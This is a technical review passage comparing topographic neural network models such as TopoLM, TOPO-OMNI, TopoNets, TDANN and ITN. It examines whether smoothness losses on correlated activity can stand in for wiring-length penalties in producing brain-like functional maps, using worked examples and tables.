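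For the contrast between verbs and nouns, $I$ was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the ordinary model. Human brain scans gave 0.96, but a scanner blurs together the activity of many neurons. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the models' responses in a similar way, $I$ rose to 0.81 in TopoLM and 0.60 in the ordinary model. Since blurring alone makes an unordered model look fairly smooth, the unblurred figures are better evidence that the loss produced a map.

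The clustering was stronger for concrete words ($I$ = 0.80) than for abstract words ($I$ = 0.23), while the ordinary model showed little clustering for either (0.11 and 0.12). This agrees with an earlier brain-imaging study, which found different responses to verbs and nouns only when the words were concrete. However, TopoLM did not reproduce the stronger response of the brain's language areas to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The ordinary model failed in much the same way, so the smoothness loss is probably not the cause.

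### One sheet for vision, sound and language

In TDANN and TopoLM every layer has its own sheet, so the maps cannot continue from one layer to the next. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) joined all the sheets into one in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They built their model, TOPO-OMNI, from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts images, sound and text. The image layers and sound layers lie side by side on the sheet, with the language layers above them. The windows for the smoothness loss can fall anywhere on the sheet, so some cross the borders between these parts.

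After each layer, a matrix $W$ converts the layer's activations into values on the sheet, and its pseudo-inverse converts them back before the next layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues initialized $W$ close to the identity matrix, so that it changed almost nothing at first, and let training adjust it. For the task loss, they trained the model to reproduce the captions that the original model had written for 4,364 videos.

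The trained sheet had clusters that responded to faces, places, speech, voices, sentences, arithmetic or reasoning about other people's beliefs. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the face cluster's responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. The correlations for places and written words, 0.63 and 0.61, were not statistically significant. Units that responded most to nearby parts of the visual field also lay close together, but the sheet had no clear pinwheels.

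On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, TOPO-OMNI scored 43.8 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the same model given the same extra training without the smoothness loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as evidence that a spatial layout doesn't have to reduce performance.

The design may explain part of this result. Converting activations to the sheet and back leaves them unchanged for any invertible $W$, so training can build much of the map inside $W$ while the rest of the model works almost as before. This helps anyone who wants to add a map to a finished model, but we can infer little from the result about how much a smoothness loss harms performance when it is used from the start of training, as in Rathi and colleagues' work.

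The version without the smoothness loss also reproduced the human response profiles about as well. What TOPO-OMNI adds is mainly where the units are.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the model to look for brain regions that nobody had described. They grouped short film clips by content, found groups that activated particular parts of the sheet, and checked brain scans of 83 people for responses to the same clips. This gave two candidate regions, one for animals and one for natural landscapes, both mainly in the prefrontal cortex. The evidence so far comes from a single dataset, and the researchers say it needs independent confirmation.

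### Comparing weights instead of activations

Another way to make neighbours respond alike is to give them similar incoming weights. Two units with the same incoming weights and the same constant have the same activation for every input. Units with different incoming weights can also respond identically. For example, if two inputs are always equal, a unit that reads only the first will match a unit that reads only the second, provided they use the same weight and constant. A weight-similarity loss is therefore stricter in this respect than a loss that correlates activations. Like a length penalty, it can be computed without running the network.

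Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, use a version called TopoLoss. They arrange the units of a layer in a rectangle and stack their incoming weights behind them, so that each input $i$ has its own map $C_i$, which shows how strongly every unit on the sheet weights that input. They then make a blurred copy $C_i'$ by shrinking the map to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. TopoLoss compares each of the $N$ maps with its copy:

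$$\text{TopoLoss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos(C_i, C_i')$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers: the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the square root of each list's sum of squares. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Blurring hardly changes a map that is already smooth, so such a map has a loss close to −1.

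Suppose six units in a row have the weights 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, −3 for some input, and blurring replaces each group of three by its average. The blurred copy is identical to the original, and the loss is −1. If the same weights alternate, as 3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3, the blurred copy is 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and the loss is only −0.33.

Deb and colleagues compare the blurring to how the developing brain prunes its connections, although TopoLoss does not remove any weights. In convolutional networks, they arrange filters rather than individual units on the sheet, so the shared weights cause no difficulty.

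Deb and colleagues trained three kinds of image network, including a larger ResNet and a transformer, and two kinds of language model with about 125 million parameters. In a ResNet-18 with maps in the same eight places as TDANN, accuracy fell by 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for TDANN by their calculation. The comparison is only approximate because they trained their network to name categories, while TDANN used SimCLR. Accuracy fell further as the weight on TopoLoss increased, dropping by 25 percent at the highest setting. On BLiMP, the smaller-scale language models did about as well as ordinary ones, and those trained on 10 billion tokens did nearly as well.

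All-TNN, a vision model by Lu and colleagues, also compares weights, but only between immediate neighbours. It has no shared filters, so units at different places in the image can learn different weights. Truong and Hasson write in *Beyond topography* that the model develops smooth maps and a human-like bias, recognizing objects more accurately where they usually appear. Without shared filters, it has many more separate weights to learn, and nobody had trained an All-TNN on ImageNet when TopoNets came out in January 2025.

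All-TNN measures the similarity of two units' weights by their cosine, which ignores overall size. A unit with weights 1 and 2 therefore counts as identical to a neighbour with weights 2 and 4, although the neighbour responds twice as strongly. Straight-line distance between the weights would count the two units as different.

### When neighbours become copies

Truong and Hasson's study (final version July 2026) compares activations and weights under the same conditions. They placed the 121 units of a small convolutional network's second-to-last layer on an 11 by 11 grid. Both losses used only pairs of immediate neighbours. One averaged $1 - r$ between their activations, and the other averaged the straight-line distance between their incoming weights. They trained ten networks at each of six strengths for each loss, plus ten ordinary networks, first on handwritten digits (MNIST) and then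 on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

Both losses produced smooth maps. Moran's $I$ was close to zero in the ordinary networks and positive in those trained with either loss, and it rose with the strength of the loss. At high strengths, accuracy fell by up to two percentage points, and it fell more with the weight loss. On MNIST, weak versions of both losses slightly improved accuracy. Surprisingly, the weight loss made the activations of neighbours slightly more similar than the activation loss did.

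The bigger difference was where the correlated units lay. Truong and Hasson measured the distance between every pair of units whose correlation exceeded a threshold. These pairs were close together with the weight loss. With the activation loss, their average distance grew as the loss got stronger, until it was close to 5.8 grid steps, the average for randomly chosen pairs. Many pairs had a correlation of almost exactly 1, and training had made neighbours alike by making units all over the grid alike.

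Truong and Hasson found the same thing in a larger test. They took a ResNet-34 already trained to recognize photographs, added a 16 by 16 grid of units and trained it further on 100 categories. All versions were about 89 percent accurate. Moran's $I$ was 0.2 to 0.3 with the activation loss and 0.40 to 0.72 with the weight loss. With the activation loss, almost every pair of units on the grid was strongly correlated.

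These networks could still distinguish 100 categories, so their units cannot have been exact copies of one another. Truong and Hasson found that most of the correlation came from a common signal that made the whole layer respond more strongly to some images than to others. When they removed this signal by rescaling the activations for each image, accuracy dropped by only about 2 percent. The network had lowered its smoothness loss with a signal that contributed little to the task, while smaller differences between units carried the useful information.

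In a preprint of the study, *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) found that the activation loss produced stripes instead of smooth maps, with a negative Moran's $I$. They attributed the stripes to pairs of neighbours that were near-copies of each other but not of the units around them. The final version reports smooth maps instead, so the stripes are not good evidence against activation losses. In both versions, the local activation loss produces many almost perfectly correlated pairs and does not keep them close together.

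A row of three units, spaced one step apart, shows how a loss that includes only neighbouring pairs allows this. The table gives the three losses for three possible sets of correlations.

| Activations of the three units | Local loss (average $1-r$) | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same: every correlation is 1 | 0 | 0.56 | undefined |
| Two neighbours are copies, the third is unrelated | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
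| Gradual: 0.5 between neighbours, 0.33 between the ends | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The local loss is lowest when all the units are the same, and it is equal for a pair of copies and a gradual map. With this loss, only the task loss discourages copying. The absolute and relative losses are both lowest for the gradual map, because they also include the pair at the ends, which should be less alike than the neighbours. When all correlations are equal, the relative loss is undefined because there is no variation to compare with distance.

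In the preprint, Truong and Hasson also tried a loss of this kind. For every pair of units on the grid, it took the squared difference between the similarity of their activations and their closeness score, then averaged the results, so it resembles the absolute loss. The resulting maps looked very different from those of the local activation loss. Truong and Hasson still preferred local losses for their main experiments, arguing that if a loss explicitly pushes distant units to respond differently, finding similar units close together shows only that training worked.

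That objection also applies to TDANN and TopoLM. Their losses require correlation to fall with distance, so a smooth layout by itself is not a discovery. Features that the losses do not specify are stronger evidence, such as the density of pinwheels, the closeness of face and body patches, or the difference between concrete and abstract words.

A loss can prevent units from copying each other without covering the whole sheet. TopoLM's windows contain at most 121 units, as many as Truong and Hasson's entire grid, but the loss compares close pairs with more distant ones within each window. The weight loss makes no such comparison, and it too is lowest when all units are the same. It still kept similar units together in these experiments, perhaps because it is harder to add a common signal through weights without also making the units' useful features alike.

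In principle, units that repeat each other carry less information, and some training methods for image networks reduce correlations for this reason. But repetition can also protect against damage. When Truong and Hasson added noise to the connections leading out of the grid, networks trained with the weight loss kept more of their accuracy than the others. They also tested the ResNet-34 with tiny changes to images, calculated to cause mistakes. The ordinary network still classified 25 percent of the images correctly whichever change they tried, compared with 50 percent for the network with the strongest weight loss. However, the ordinary network usually did best when random pixels were turned black or white.

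## Is correlated activity a fair substitute for short wiring?

Researchers who train networks with a smoothness loss often justify it by arguing that it shortens wiring. Connections use space and energy in a brain, so neurons with many connections between them should sit close together. Placing neurons with similar responses side by side should then shorten the wiring too, but only if heavily connected neurons also respond alike, which is not necessarily true.

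### From wire length to correlation

The substitution goes back to the first version of TDANN. In *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, Lee and DiCarlo (2019) used the similarity of each pair of neurons' responses to approximate wiring cost, rather than minimizing that cost directly. They reasoned that neurons with more similar responses should be closer together to keep wiring costs low.

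Lee and DiCarlo gave the units in one late layer of AlexNet, an older image network, random positions on a sheet. They then trained the network to name objects, penalizing it whenever the correlations between units departed from a target curve. The curve came from recordings in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. In the trained networks, units that preferred faces formed clusters much like the face patches of macaques. Lee and DiCarlo concluded that minimizing wiring cost may explain how such maps develop, although no part of their training loss measured wiring.

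Rathi and colleagues described smoothness as an "efficiently computable proxy for neural wiring length", citing a 2020 paper by Lee and colleagues. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave a similar justification for TOPO-OMNI in 2026.

In an artificial network, however, wire length is easy to compute. A length penalty takes one multiplication per weight, while the smoothness loss needs a correlation for every pair of units it includes. A TopoLM layer has 306,936 pairs, but the loss samples only some of them.

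Substituting correlated activity for short wiring makes more sense if the correlation stands in for wires that the model lacks. Neurons in the cortex connect sideways to other neurons in their own area, but TDANN and TopoLM have no connections between units on the same sheet.

### When the two costs agree

Take a trained network, keep its weights and activations fixed, and ask only which unit should go in which of a fixed set of slots. Suppose that the strength of each connection is a rising linear function of the correlation between the two units:

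$$|w_{ij}| = \alpha + \beta\, r_{ij}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

The wire length of any layout is then

$$\sum |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij} = \alpha \sum d_{ij} + \beta \sum r_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Moving units between slots does not change the set of distances, so the first term is constant. The layout with the shortest wiring therefore has the smallest sum of $r \times d$.

The units K, L and M from the first section are an example. K and L have a correlation of 0.9, and the other two pairs have 0.1. If connection strength depends on correlation as $|w| = 1 + 10r$, the connection between K and L has strength 10 and the others have strength 2. The order K, L, M then has a wire length of 16, and K, M, L has 24. Their smoothness losses were 0.5 and 2, so K, L, M is lower on both measures.

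The relative smoothness loss differs slightly from the sum of $r \times d$ because it uses the closeness score $1/(d+1)$. With fixed slots and activations, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the sum of $r \times d/(d+1)$. For very short distances, $d/(d+1)$ is almost equal to $d$, but it never exceeds 1. Increasing $d$ from 1 to 2 adds 0.17, while increasing it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.009. Even when connection strength and correlation match perfectly, the smoothness loss is therefore barely affected by differences in length between long wires.

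*Optimizing Cortical Mappings* describes a general measure of how well a map preserves similarity, with minimal wiring as a special case. A layout gets the best possible score if ranking all pairs of units by closeness gives exactly the same order as ranking them by correlation. Connection strength then only has to rise with correlation, linearly or not, for that layout to have the shortest wiring too.

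Such perfect layouts are probably rare, because units on a flat sheet can differ in only two directions while their responses can differ in many more. When no perfect layout exists, the choice of measure matters a lot. *A Unifying Objective Function for Topographic Mappings* (Goodhill and Sejnowski, 1997) compared several special cases of a general measure on a very simple problem and found that they favoured very different maps.

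The equivalence also covers only the placement of units, but training also changes the weights. Suppose a unit outputs its summed input, or zero if that sum is negative. Halving its incoming weights and bias while doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs and all correlations unchanged, so the smoothness loss stays the same. The length penalty usually changes.

### What the wiring theory of maps assumes

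*Maps in the Brain* (Chklovskii and Koulakov, 2004) links maps to wiring through a thought experiment. Suppose we moved the neurons of a cortical area to random places but kept every connection. The map would disappear, but each neuron would respond as before, ignoring chemicals that diffuse between cells. The area therefore has permutation symmetry. The two versions of the area differ only in the length of their wiring, so Chklovskii and Koulakov argue that if evolution favoured the map, it must have done so because the map shortens the wires.

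The map that minimizes wiring length depends on which neurons connect to each other. Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), in *Orientation Preference Patterns in Mammalian Visual Cortex*, studied this dependence for neurons that prefer edges at different angles. They considered only connections within the cortex, which supply most of a cortical neuron's inputs. They fixed the number of connections each neuron made to neurons at each difference in preferred angle, then used a computer to search for the layout with the shortest total wiring.

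| Connections of each neuron | Layout with the shortest wiring |
|---|---|
| Equally many to all angles | Even mixture with no map |
| Most to similar angles, with a broad peak (82 degrees wide) | Parallel stripes with smoothly changing angles |
| Most to similar angles, with a narrower peak (35 degrees) | Lattice of pinwheels |
| Most to similar angles, with a still narrower peak (28 degrees) | Smooth zones separated by sharp breaks |

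If neurons connect equally to neurons that prefer every angle, a smooth map needs longer wiring than a mixed arrangement. Rats seem to have a mixed arrangement in V1, even though their individual neurons are well tuned to particular angles.

Even when neurons connect most to others with similar preferences, the smoothest map may not have the shortest wiring. Neurons that prefer similar angles presumably respond alike, so for all three peaks the number of connections rises with correlation. But as the peak narrows, the layout with the shortest wiring changes from stripes to pinwheels. For narrow peaks, pinwheels and breaks shorten the wiring by more than 30 percent compared with the best smooth stripes. The two costs can therefore favor different layouts even when more correlated neurons share more connections.

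In a smaller example, Koulakov and Chklovskii (2002), in *Ocular dominance patterns and the wire length minimization*, placed neurons that respond mainly to one eye on a square grid, half of them for each eye, and gave each neuron eight connections. If each neuron has four connections to each eye's neurons, a checkerboard needs 9.67 grid steps of wire per neuron and stripes need 10.24. If it has five connections to neurons for the same eye and three to neurons for the other, stripes need 9.67 and a mixed layout needs 10.24. If neurons for the same eye respond more alike, and their correlations stay the same under both connection rules, a smoothness loss is lower for stripes in both cases, so minimizing it would favor the layout with more wire under the first rule.

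Minimizing wire length can also mean keeping similar neurons apart. Chklovskii and Koulakov discuss an imaginary area that mixes the neurons of V1 with those of V2, the next visual area, so that neurons responding to the same spot in the visual field sit side by side. The mixture would shorten the connections between V1 and V2 but lengthen those within each area. Graeme Mitchison had earlier predicted that, for typical numbers of connections in mammals, separate areas need less wire. A smoothness loss could favour the mixture, to the extent that V1 and V2 neurons for the same spot respond alike.

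Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001) warn that a neuron's responses need not reflect which neurons it connects to, because connections vary in strength and some are inhibitory. Other work on maps assumes that they do. Mitchison, in *A Type of Duality Between Self-Organizing Maps and Minimal Wiring*, describes minimal wiring as keeping wires short between neurons with similar receptive fields, which respond to similar patterns in similar places. The difficulty behind this assumption, as Osindero explains in *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2004), is that a modeller cannot tell which neurons should connect without knowing what the cortex computes.

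The assumption has some support in V1. Koulakov and Chklovskii cite measurements in which neurons connected most to others with similar preferred angles, with a peak 20 to 40 degrees wide.

On a larger scale, though, the cortex does not have the shortest possible wiring. In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, a computer search shortened the wiring between areas of the macaque cortex by up to 32 percent just by rearranging the areas. Short wiring may still explain the maps within an area, but we cannot assume that wiring is minimal.

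### Four units that reverse the ranking

The two objectives can conflict completely in a network of only four units. The units, a1, a2, b1 and b2, occupy four slots spaced one step apart along a line. Units with the same letter have a correlation of 0.9, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. The only connections, each of strength 1, join a1 to b1 and a2 to b2.

| Order | Wire length | Relative smoothness loss |
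|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 4 | 0.32 |
| b1, a1, a2, b2 | 2 | 1.19 |
| a1, b1, a2, b2 | 2 | 1.49 |

Putting the letters together gives the lowest smoothness loss but doubles the wire length. None of the 24 orders minimizes both smoothness loss and wire length. The eight with the lowest smoothness loss all have a wire length of 4, and the eight with the shortest wiring all have a smoothness loss of at least 1.19. The layouts with short wiring keep each connected pair together as a small structural module, while the smooth ones group similar units into patches.

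Units a1 and b1 can be connected without being correlated. Suppose a1's activation varies symmetrically around zero and b1 outputs the square of its input. Then b1 depends entirely on a1, but their correlation is 0 because b1 gives the same output for a value and its negative. If a2 and b2 work the same way, and a1 and a2 follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, then b1 and b2 have a correlation of 0.81. This network is very close to the one in the example.

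Inhibition can cause an even sharper conflict. If one unit silences another through a strong negative weight, their activities may be negatively correlated. Moving them closer shortens the wiring but tends to raise the smoothness loss.

### Networks without connections inside a layer

The connected units in the four-unit example share a sheet, whereas those in a feedforward network such as TDANN are always on different sheets. A smooth sheet can still shorten the connections to other sheets, but only if units that respond alike also have similar weights.

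To see why, hold all the other units in place and consider unit $i$ at position $x$ on a line. Apart from a constant for the steps between layers, its share of the length penalty is

$$c_i(x) = \sum_k |w_{ki}|\,|x - x_k| + \sum_m |w_{im}|\,|x - x_m|$$

The first sum covers the unit's incoming connections and the second its outgoing ones. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights have the same $c(x)$, so their wiring is shortest at the same place. They cannot share a slot, but they should usually end up close together unless other units compete for the slots nearby. If they also have the same constant, they respond identically, so a smoothness loss and a length penalty both favor placing them close together.

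But units can respond alike without having similar incoming weights, as when two units receive different inputs that are always equal. Suppose those inputs lie ten steps apart and both weights are 1. The total sideways wire length is 0 if each unit sits directly above its own input, but at least 9 if the units sit side by side.

Units can also respond alike but send their outputs to different places. For example, two units may have identical incoming weights and constants, but one sends its output to the left end of the next sheet and the other to the right end. If these outgoing connections are strong enough, the wiring is shortest when the units are far apart. The smoothness loss for their layer does not depend on where the outputs go.

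Units with similar wiring may even respond in opposite ways. Suppose two units have incoming weights of equal size but opposite sign, and outgoing weights of equal size. They have the same $c(x)$, so their wiring is shortest at the same place, but one is active when the other is silent. If their summed inputs are normally distributed around zero and both replace negative sums with zero, their correlation is −0.47.

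This could not happen if all weights had to be positive, because equally strong connections would then have equal weights. That may help explain why the Interactive Topographic Network (ITN), a vision model trained with a length penalty, developed a clear map only when its designers also restricted the signs of its connections.

The smoothness loss also does not line up one sheet with the next. A face patch could lie in the top left corner of one sheet and the bottom right corner of the next, so the connections between the patches would be long even if both sheets were perfectly smooth. TDANN limits this problem by giving the units in every layer rough positions based on the image.

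TopoLM assigns positions randomly in each layer, which prevents the same spatial pattern from repeating across layers. If the sheets lay on top of one another, that repetition could keep the connections between layers short. Rathi and colleagues randomized the positions to abstract away from the forward flow of signals, because the brain's hierarchy is organized very differently from a language model's. That is reasonable for a model of cortical maps, but it means that TopoLM's smooth layouts are not evidence of short wiring between its layers.

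### The virtual-fibre test

Margalit and colleagues tested whether smoother sheets in TDANN need less wiring between them. They did not add up the lengths of the model's own connections. Instead, they estimated the length of the fibres needed to link the active parts of two adjacent layers:

1. They showed the network a photograph and picked out the most active units in both layers, the top 5 percent in early layers and the top 1 percent in late ones.
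2. On the first sheet, they placed the starting points of fibres at the centres of clusters of active units. They added fibres until the average distance from an active unit to its nearest fibre was no more than 0.9 millimetres in early layers or 10 millimetres in late ones.
3. On the second sheet, they divided the active units into the same number of clusters and ended one fibre at the centre of each.
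4. They paired the starting points with the end points so that the total length was as small as possible.

The model does not define how two sheets lie relative to each other. Margalit and colleagues therefore placed them side by side in one plane, tried all four directions and averaged the results.

Photographs produced local clusters of activity in the late layers of every network trained with the smoothness loss. As the weight on this loss rose, the fibres became shorter but the network became less accurate at recognizing objects. Fibres were shorter in TDANN than in versions trained to categorize photographs or trained with the absolute loss. Margalit and colleagues conclude that low to intermediate weights give the best balance between performance and wiring. But that judgement depends on how much accuracy one would give up to save a millimetre of fibre, which the test does not establish.

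The calculation of fibre length doesn't use the model's weights, so two networks with the same activations and positions would have the same fibre length even if their connections were completely different. The test mostly measures how tightly the active units cluster.

The sheet that Margalit and colleagues compare with higher visual cortex is 70 millimetres wide, so a fibre to a neighbouring sheet of the same size is typically about 70 millimetres long. By a rough estimate, connecting the two sheets takes seven or eight fibres if the active units are spread evenly, but only one if they form a single tight cluster on each sheet. The smoothness loss gathers units that respond together, so it very likely shortens the wiring.

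The result may still be relevant to brains. If much of the wiring needed to link two areas depends on the number and length of fibre bundles, then connecting a few compact patches would take less wiring than connecting scattered neurons. But the test does not show that TDANN's strong connections are short, which is what a length penalty would measure.

### How shared weights complicate a length penalty

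Margalit and colleagues say they had to approach wire length indirectly because of weight sharing, the use of the same filters all over the image. One filter weight corresponds to many connections of different lengths.

Suppose one filter weight joins units 1 millimetre apart on the left side of a sheet and 9 millimetres apart on the right, while another joins units 9 millimetres apart on the left and 1 on the right. Ideally, training would keep the first connection only on the left and the second only on the right. But removing a weight removes it everywhere, and a length penalty multiplies both weights by the same total distance of 10 millimetres. If units were placed at random and the filter were applied at many locations, the totals for different weights would be nearly equal, and the length penalty would act almost like an L1 penalty.

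Weight sharing also makes it harder for smooth maps to form, and Margalit and colleagues solved this by choosing the units' positions before the main training. They first trained a network without the smoothness loss and gave its units rough positions based on the image. They then tried swapping pairs of units within small windows, undoing any swap that made nearby units' responses to striped patterns less alike. After 500 attempted swaps in each of 10,000 randomly chosen windows, they fixed the positions, reset the weights to random values and trained the network again with the smoothness loss.

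Researchers could run a similar search for positions that shorten a trained network's connections, much as BIMT does when it swaps units. Weight sharing therefore makes a length penalty less effective, but researchers can still work with wire length directly. Once they have decided how to place the sheets, they could also add up the length of every connection in a finished TDANN, weighted by its strength. This would test the substitution more directly than virtual fibres do.

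The argument also does not apply to TopoLM. A transformer uses the same weights for every word, but each connection between two units has its own weight, so training can weaken a long connection without weakening others elsewhere on the sheet.

### Does the loss build in what it should explain?

The designers of ITN object to the early version of TDANN for a different reason. In their view, a loss based on correlations imposes a layout already measured in the cortex instead of deriving it from realistic limits on connections. Neurons that are farther apart have less correlated responses, and a theory of cortical maps should explain why. The designers add that such a loss can account for the layout within one area but not for how maps in successive areas relate to each other.

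This criticism applies most strongly to Lee and DiCarlo's model, because its target curve came directly from macaque recordings. The newer TDANN has no such curve, although Margalit and colleagues still require correlation to fall with distance and base the sheet and window sizes on measurements of real brains.

Margalit and colleagues find it informative that the virtual fibres became shorter when neighbouring units responded more alike, even though they did not build in short wiring. They suggest that a local rule within each area might be enough to shorten the wiring between areas. A developing brain would then not have to measure or control the length of its long fibres. Evolution could have favoured the local rule because it shortens wiring, even if the rule involves only the responses of neighbouring neurons.

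This makes smoothness a possible mechanism of brain development as well as a computational substitute for wire length. Margalit and colleagues leave open whether brains develop this way or by shortening connections directly. The two mechanisms would be easiest to tell apart in neurons that connect strongly but respond differently, like a1 and b1. Shortening connections directly should bring such neurons close together, whereas a rule based only on similar responses would not draw them together.

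## Which loss yields structural modules and which yields functional maps

In experiments, smoothness losses produce functional maps, although a loss that included only immediate neighbours gave stripes in one version of Truong and Hasson's study. Length penalties tend to make networks more structurally modular, but they can also produce maps, especially if some connections can only be positive. Nobody seems to have measured whether smoothness losses also produce structural modules.

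### How ITN works

The most thorough test of whether a length penalty can produce a map is ITN, from Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut's *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (2022). They asked whether learning could produce the clusters of neurons for faces, objects and scenes in the inferior temporal cortex, without evolution having built in a separate area for each.

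Images pass through an encoder, a 50-layer convolutional network (ResNet-50) that the researchers trained in advance and then froze. The encoder has no spatial layout of the kind they wanted to study. Its output goes through three areas in sequence, each a square sheet of 32 by 32 positions. In the main version, every position holds one excitatory unit, with only positive outgoing weights, and one inhibitory unit, with only negative outgoing weights. Both kinds connect to other units in their own area, but only excitatory units connect to the next area. A final layer has one unit for each category the network must recognize.

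The length penalty covers connections within and between areas:

$$L_w = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2 \, \frac{w_{ij}^2}{1 + w_{ij}^2}$$

Because the distance is squared, a connection that is twice as long incurs four times the penalty, whereas in BIMT the sideways part of the penalty only doubles. The penalty also levels off as a weight grows. A weight of 1 incurs half the maximum penalty for its length and a weight of 3 incurs nine tenths, so strengthening a strong connection adds little. Positions run from 0 to 1 in each direction, and the step from one area to the next adds no distance, so a connection to the unit at the same position in the next area incurs no penalty.

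Blauch and colleagues trained the three areas on 100 people's faces, 100 kinds of objects and animals and 100 kinds of scenes, with 500 images of each. They mixed all the images together and gave the network no information about which categories belonged to the same domain. It recognized 86.4 percent of new face images, 81.8 percent of objects and 65.9 percent of scenes.

The trained sheets had clusters of units that preferred faces, objects or scenes. The clusters were in roughly the same places in all three areas, because the unpenalized connections link matching positions in successive areas. A smoothness loss that treats each sheet separately does not align clusters this way. Correlations between units also fell smoothly with distance, much as they do in macaques, although the training loss did not compare the units' activations. This held even when Blauch and colleagues used only images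 of objects, so the pattern did not come only from the boundaries between domains. Each domain also had finer gradients, for example between animate and inanimate objects or indoor and outdoor scenes.

### What happens without the sign constraints

To find out which ingredients the map needs, the researchers removed them one at a time. They scored the general smoothness of each layout with

$$T_g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j} \frac{z(r_{ij})}{d_{ij}}$$

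Here $m$ is the number of pairs, and $z(r_{ij})$ is a pair's correlation minus the average over all pairs, divided by the standard deviation. For the units K, L and M from the first section, $T_g$ is 0.12 in the order K, L, M and −0.24 in the order K, M, L.

Because the $z$ values add up to zero, $T_g$ equals the correlation between $r$ and $1/d$, multiplied by a number that depends only on the positions. TDANN's smoothness loss is one minus the correlation between $r$ and $1/(d+1)$. $T_g$, the score for ITN's maps, is therefore almost the same quantity that TDANN is trained to increase. A second score, $T_d$, replaces the correlation with how closely two units' preferences for faces, objects and scenes agree.

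All the versions in this table have the length penalty.

| Version of ITN | Map of faces, objects and scenes | Correlation falls with distance |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints on signs | None | Very weakly |
| Separate excitatory and inhibitory units, both sending connections forward | Weaker than in the full model | Strongly |
| Only positive connections forward, no separate inhibitory units | Strong | Strongly |
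| Only positive connections forward, no learned connections within an area | Strong | Strongly |
| Full model | Strong | Strongly |

The length penalty alone did not produce the map. Requiring the connections between areas to be positive restored it, even without separate inhibitory units or any learned connections within an area. Leaving out those within-area connections reduced accuracy by more than four percentage points, while the other versions were within about one point of each other.

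In the published study, Blauch and colleagues chose the penalty strength with the highest $T_g$ for each version separately, yet still found that a preference for local connections was by itself "insufficient to drive substantial topographic organization". A poorly chosen penalty strength therefore does not explain the missing map.

The sign constraints alone did not produce the map either. As the length penalty increased, clusters for the three domains gradually appeared and correlations began to fall with distance. Accuracy fell by only about 0.4 percent of its value for each tenfold increase in the penalty.

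### Why positive connections help

The length penalty makes neighbouring units take most of their input from the same small part of the previous area. They can still respond differently, because the penalty doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. Suppose two neighbours both receive input from units U and V, whose activations vary independently and by equal amounts. One neighbour has a weight of 1 on both inputs, and the other has a weight of 1 on U and −1 on V. Their summed inputs have a correlation of 0, although the length penalty is the same as if their weights were identical.

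If all the weights must be positive, the correlation between two neighbours can be 0 only if they share no inputs. With weights of 3 and 1 for one neighbour and 1 and 3 for the other, it is 0.6. Local positive connections therefore push neighbours toward similar responses without setting a target for that similarity.

Something also has to stop the whole sheet from responding alike. The task helps, since the network cannot distinguish 300 categories if every unit has the same activation. ITN also rescales the summed inputs in each area so that their average is zero and their spread is fixed, which makes it hard for all the units to be active at once. The designers compare the result to a self-organizing map, in which neighbours cooperate while the sheet as a whole competes.

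They think that separating excitatory from inhibitory units helps for a different reason. An excitatory unit can suppress another unit only through an inhibitory one, and the length penalty favours nearby inhibitory units. This strengthens the pressure for units that must influence each other to be neighbours.

It is unclear why, at the same penalty strength, the version without sign constraints had the highest wiring cost, mostly from connections between areas. That version could have used only positive weights, so the layout with the lower wiring cost was available to it. Perhaps its slightly higher accuracy outweighed the added wiring penalty. Or perhaps training got stuck in a poor arrangement, the problem BIMT's swaps are meant to solve. ITN has no swaps, and adding them to this version would help distinguish the two explanations.

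A length penalty can also affect where on the sheet a cluster forms. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, kept the positive forward connections and added a length penalty on connections from an earlier visual area, whose units are positioned by the part of the image they respond to. They usually showed scenes larger than faces, since scenes tend to fill our field of view. In every training run, clusters for faces and scenes then formed at opposite ends of the sheet, as they do in people. Without the added penalty, the network still formed clusters, but their locations changed from run to run.

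### ITN and TDANN compared with human brains

Margalit and colleagues, who designed TDANN, compared it with a version of ITN trained, like TDANN, on ImageNet rather than on equal numbers of faces, objects and scenes. They showed both networks the same 1,440 grey pictures and compared the responses with the human brain scans they had used to assess TDANN.

| Measure | People | TDANN | ITN variant |
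|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of preferences | – | No significant difference from people | No significant difference from people |
| Number of patches | – | No significant difference | More than twice as many |
| Average size of patches | – | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overlap of face and body preferences | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Overlap of face and place preferences | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.36 |
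| Agreement with people on which categories have similar response patterns | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

TDANN matched humans more closely on most measures, but ITN matched them more closely on the overlap between faces and places. Both networks' maps were about as smooth as the human ones, so a map's smoothness does not show which loss produced it.

Factors other than the two losses may have affected this comparison. Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of TDANN's smoothness loss partly by comparing the model with the same kinds of brain data, an advantage that ITN probably did not have. They also set the smoothing and thresholds for finding patches separately for each kind of model, which can affect the number of patches.

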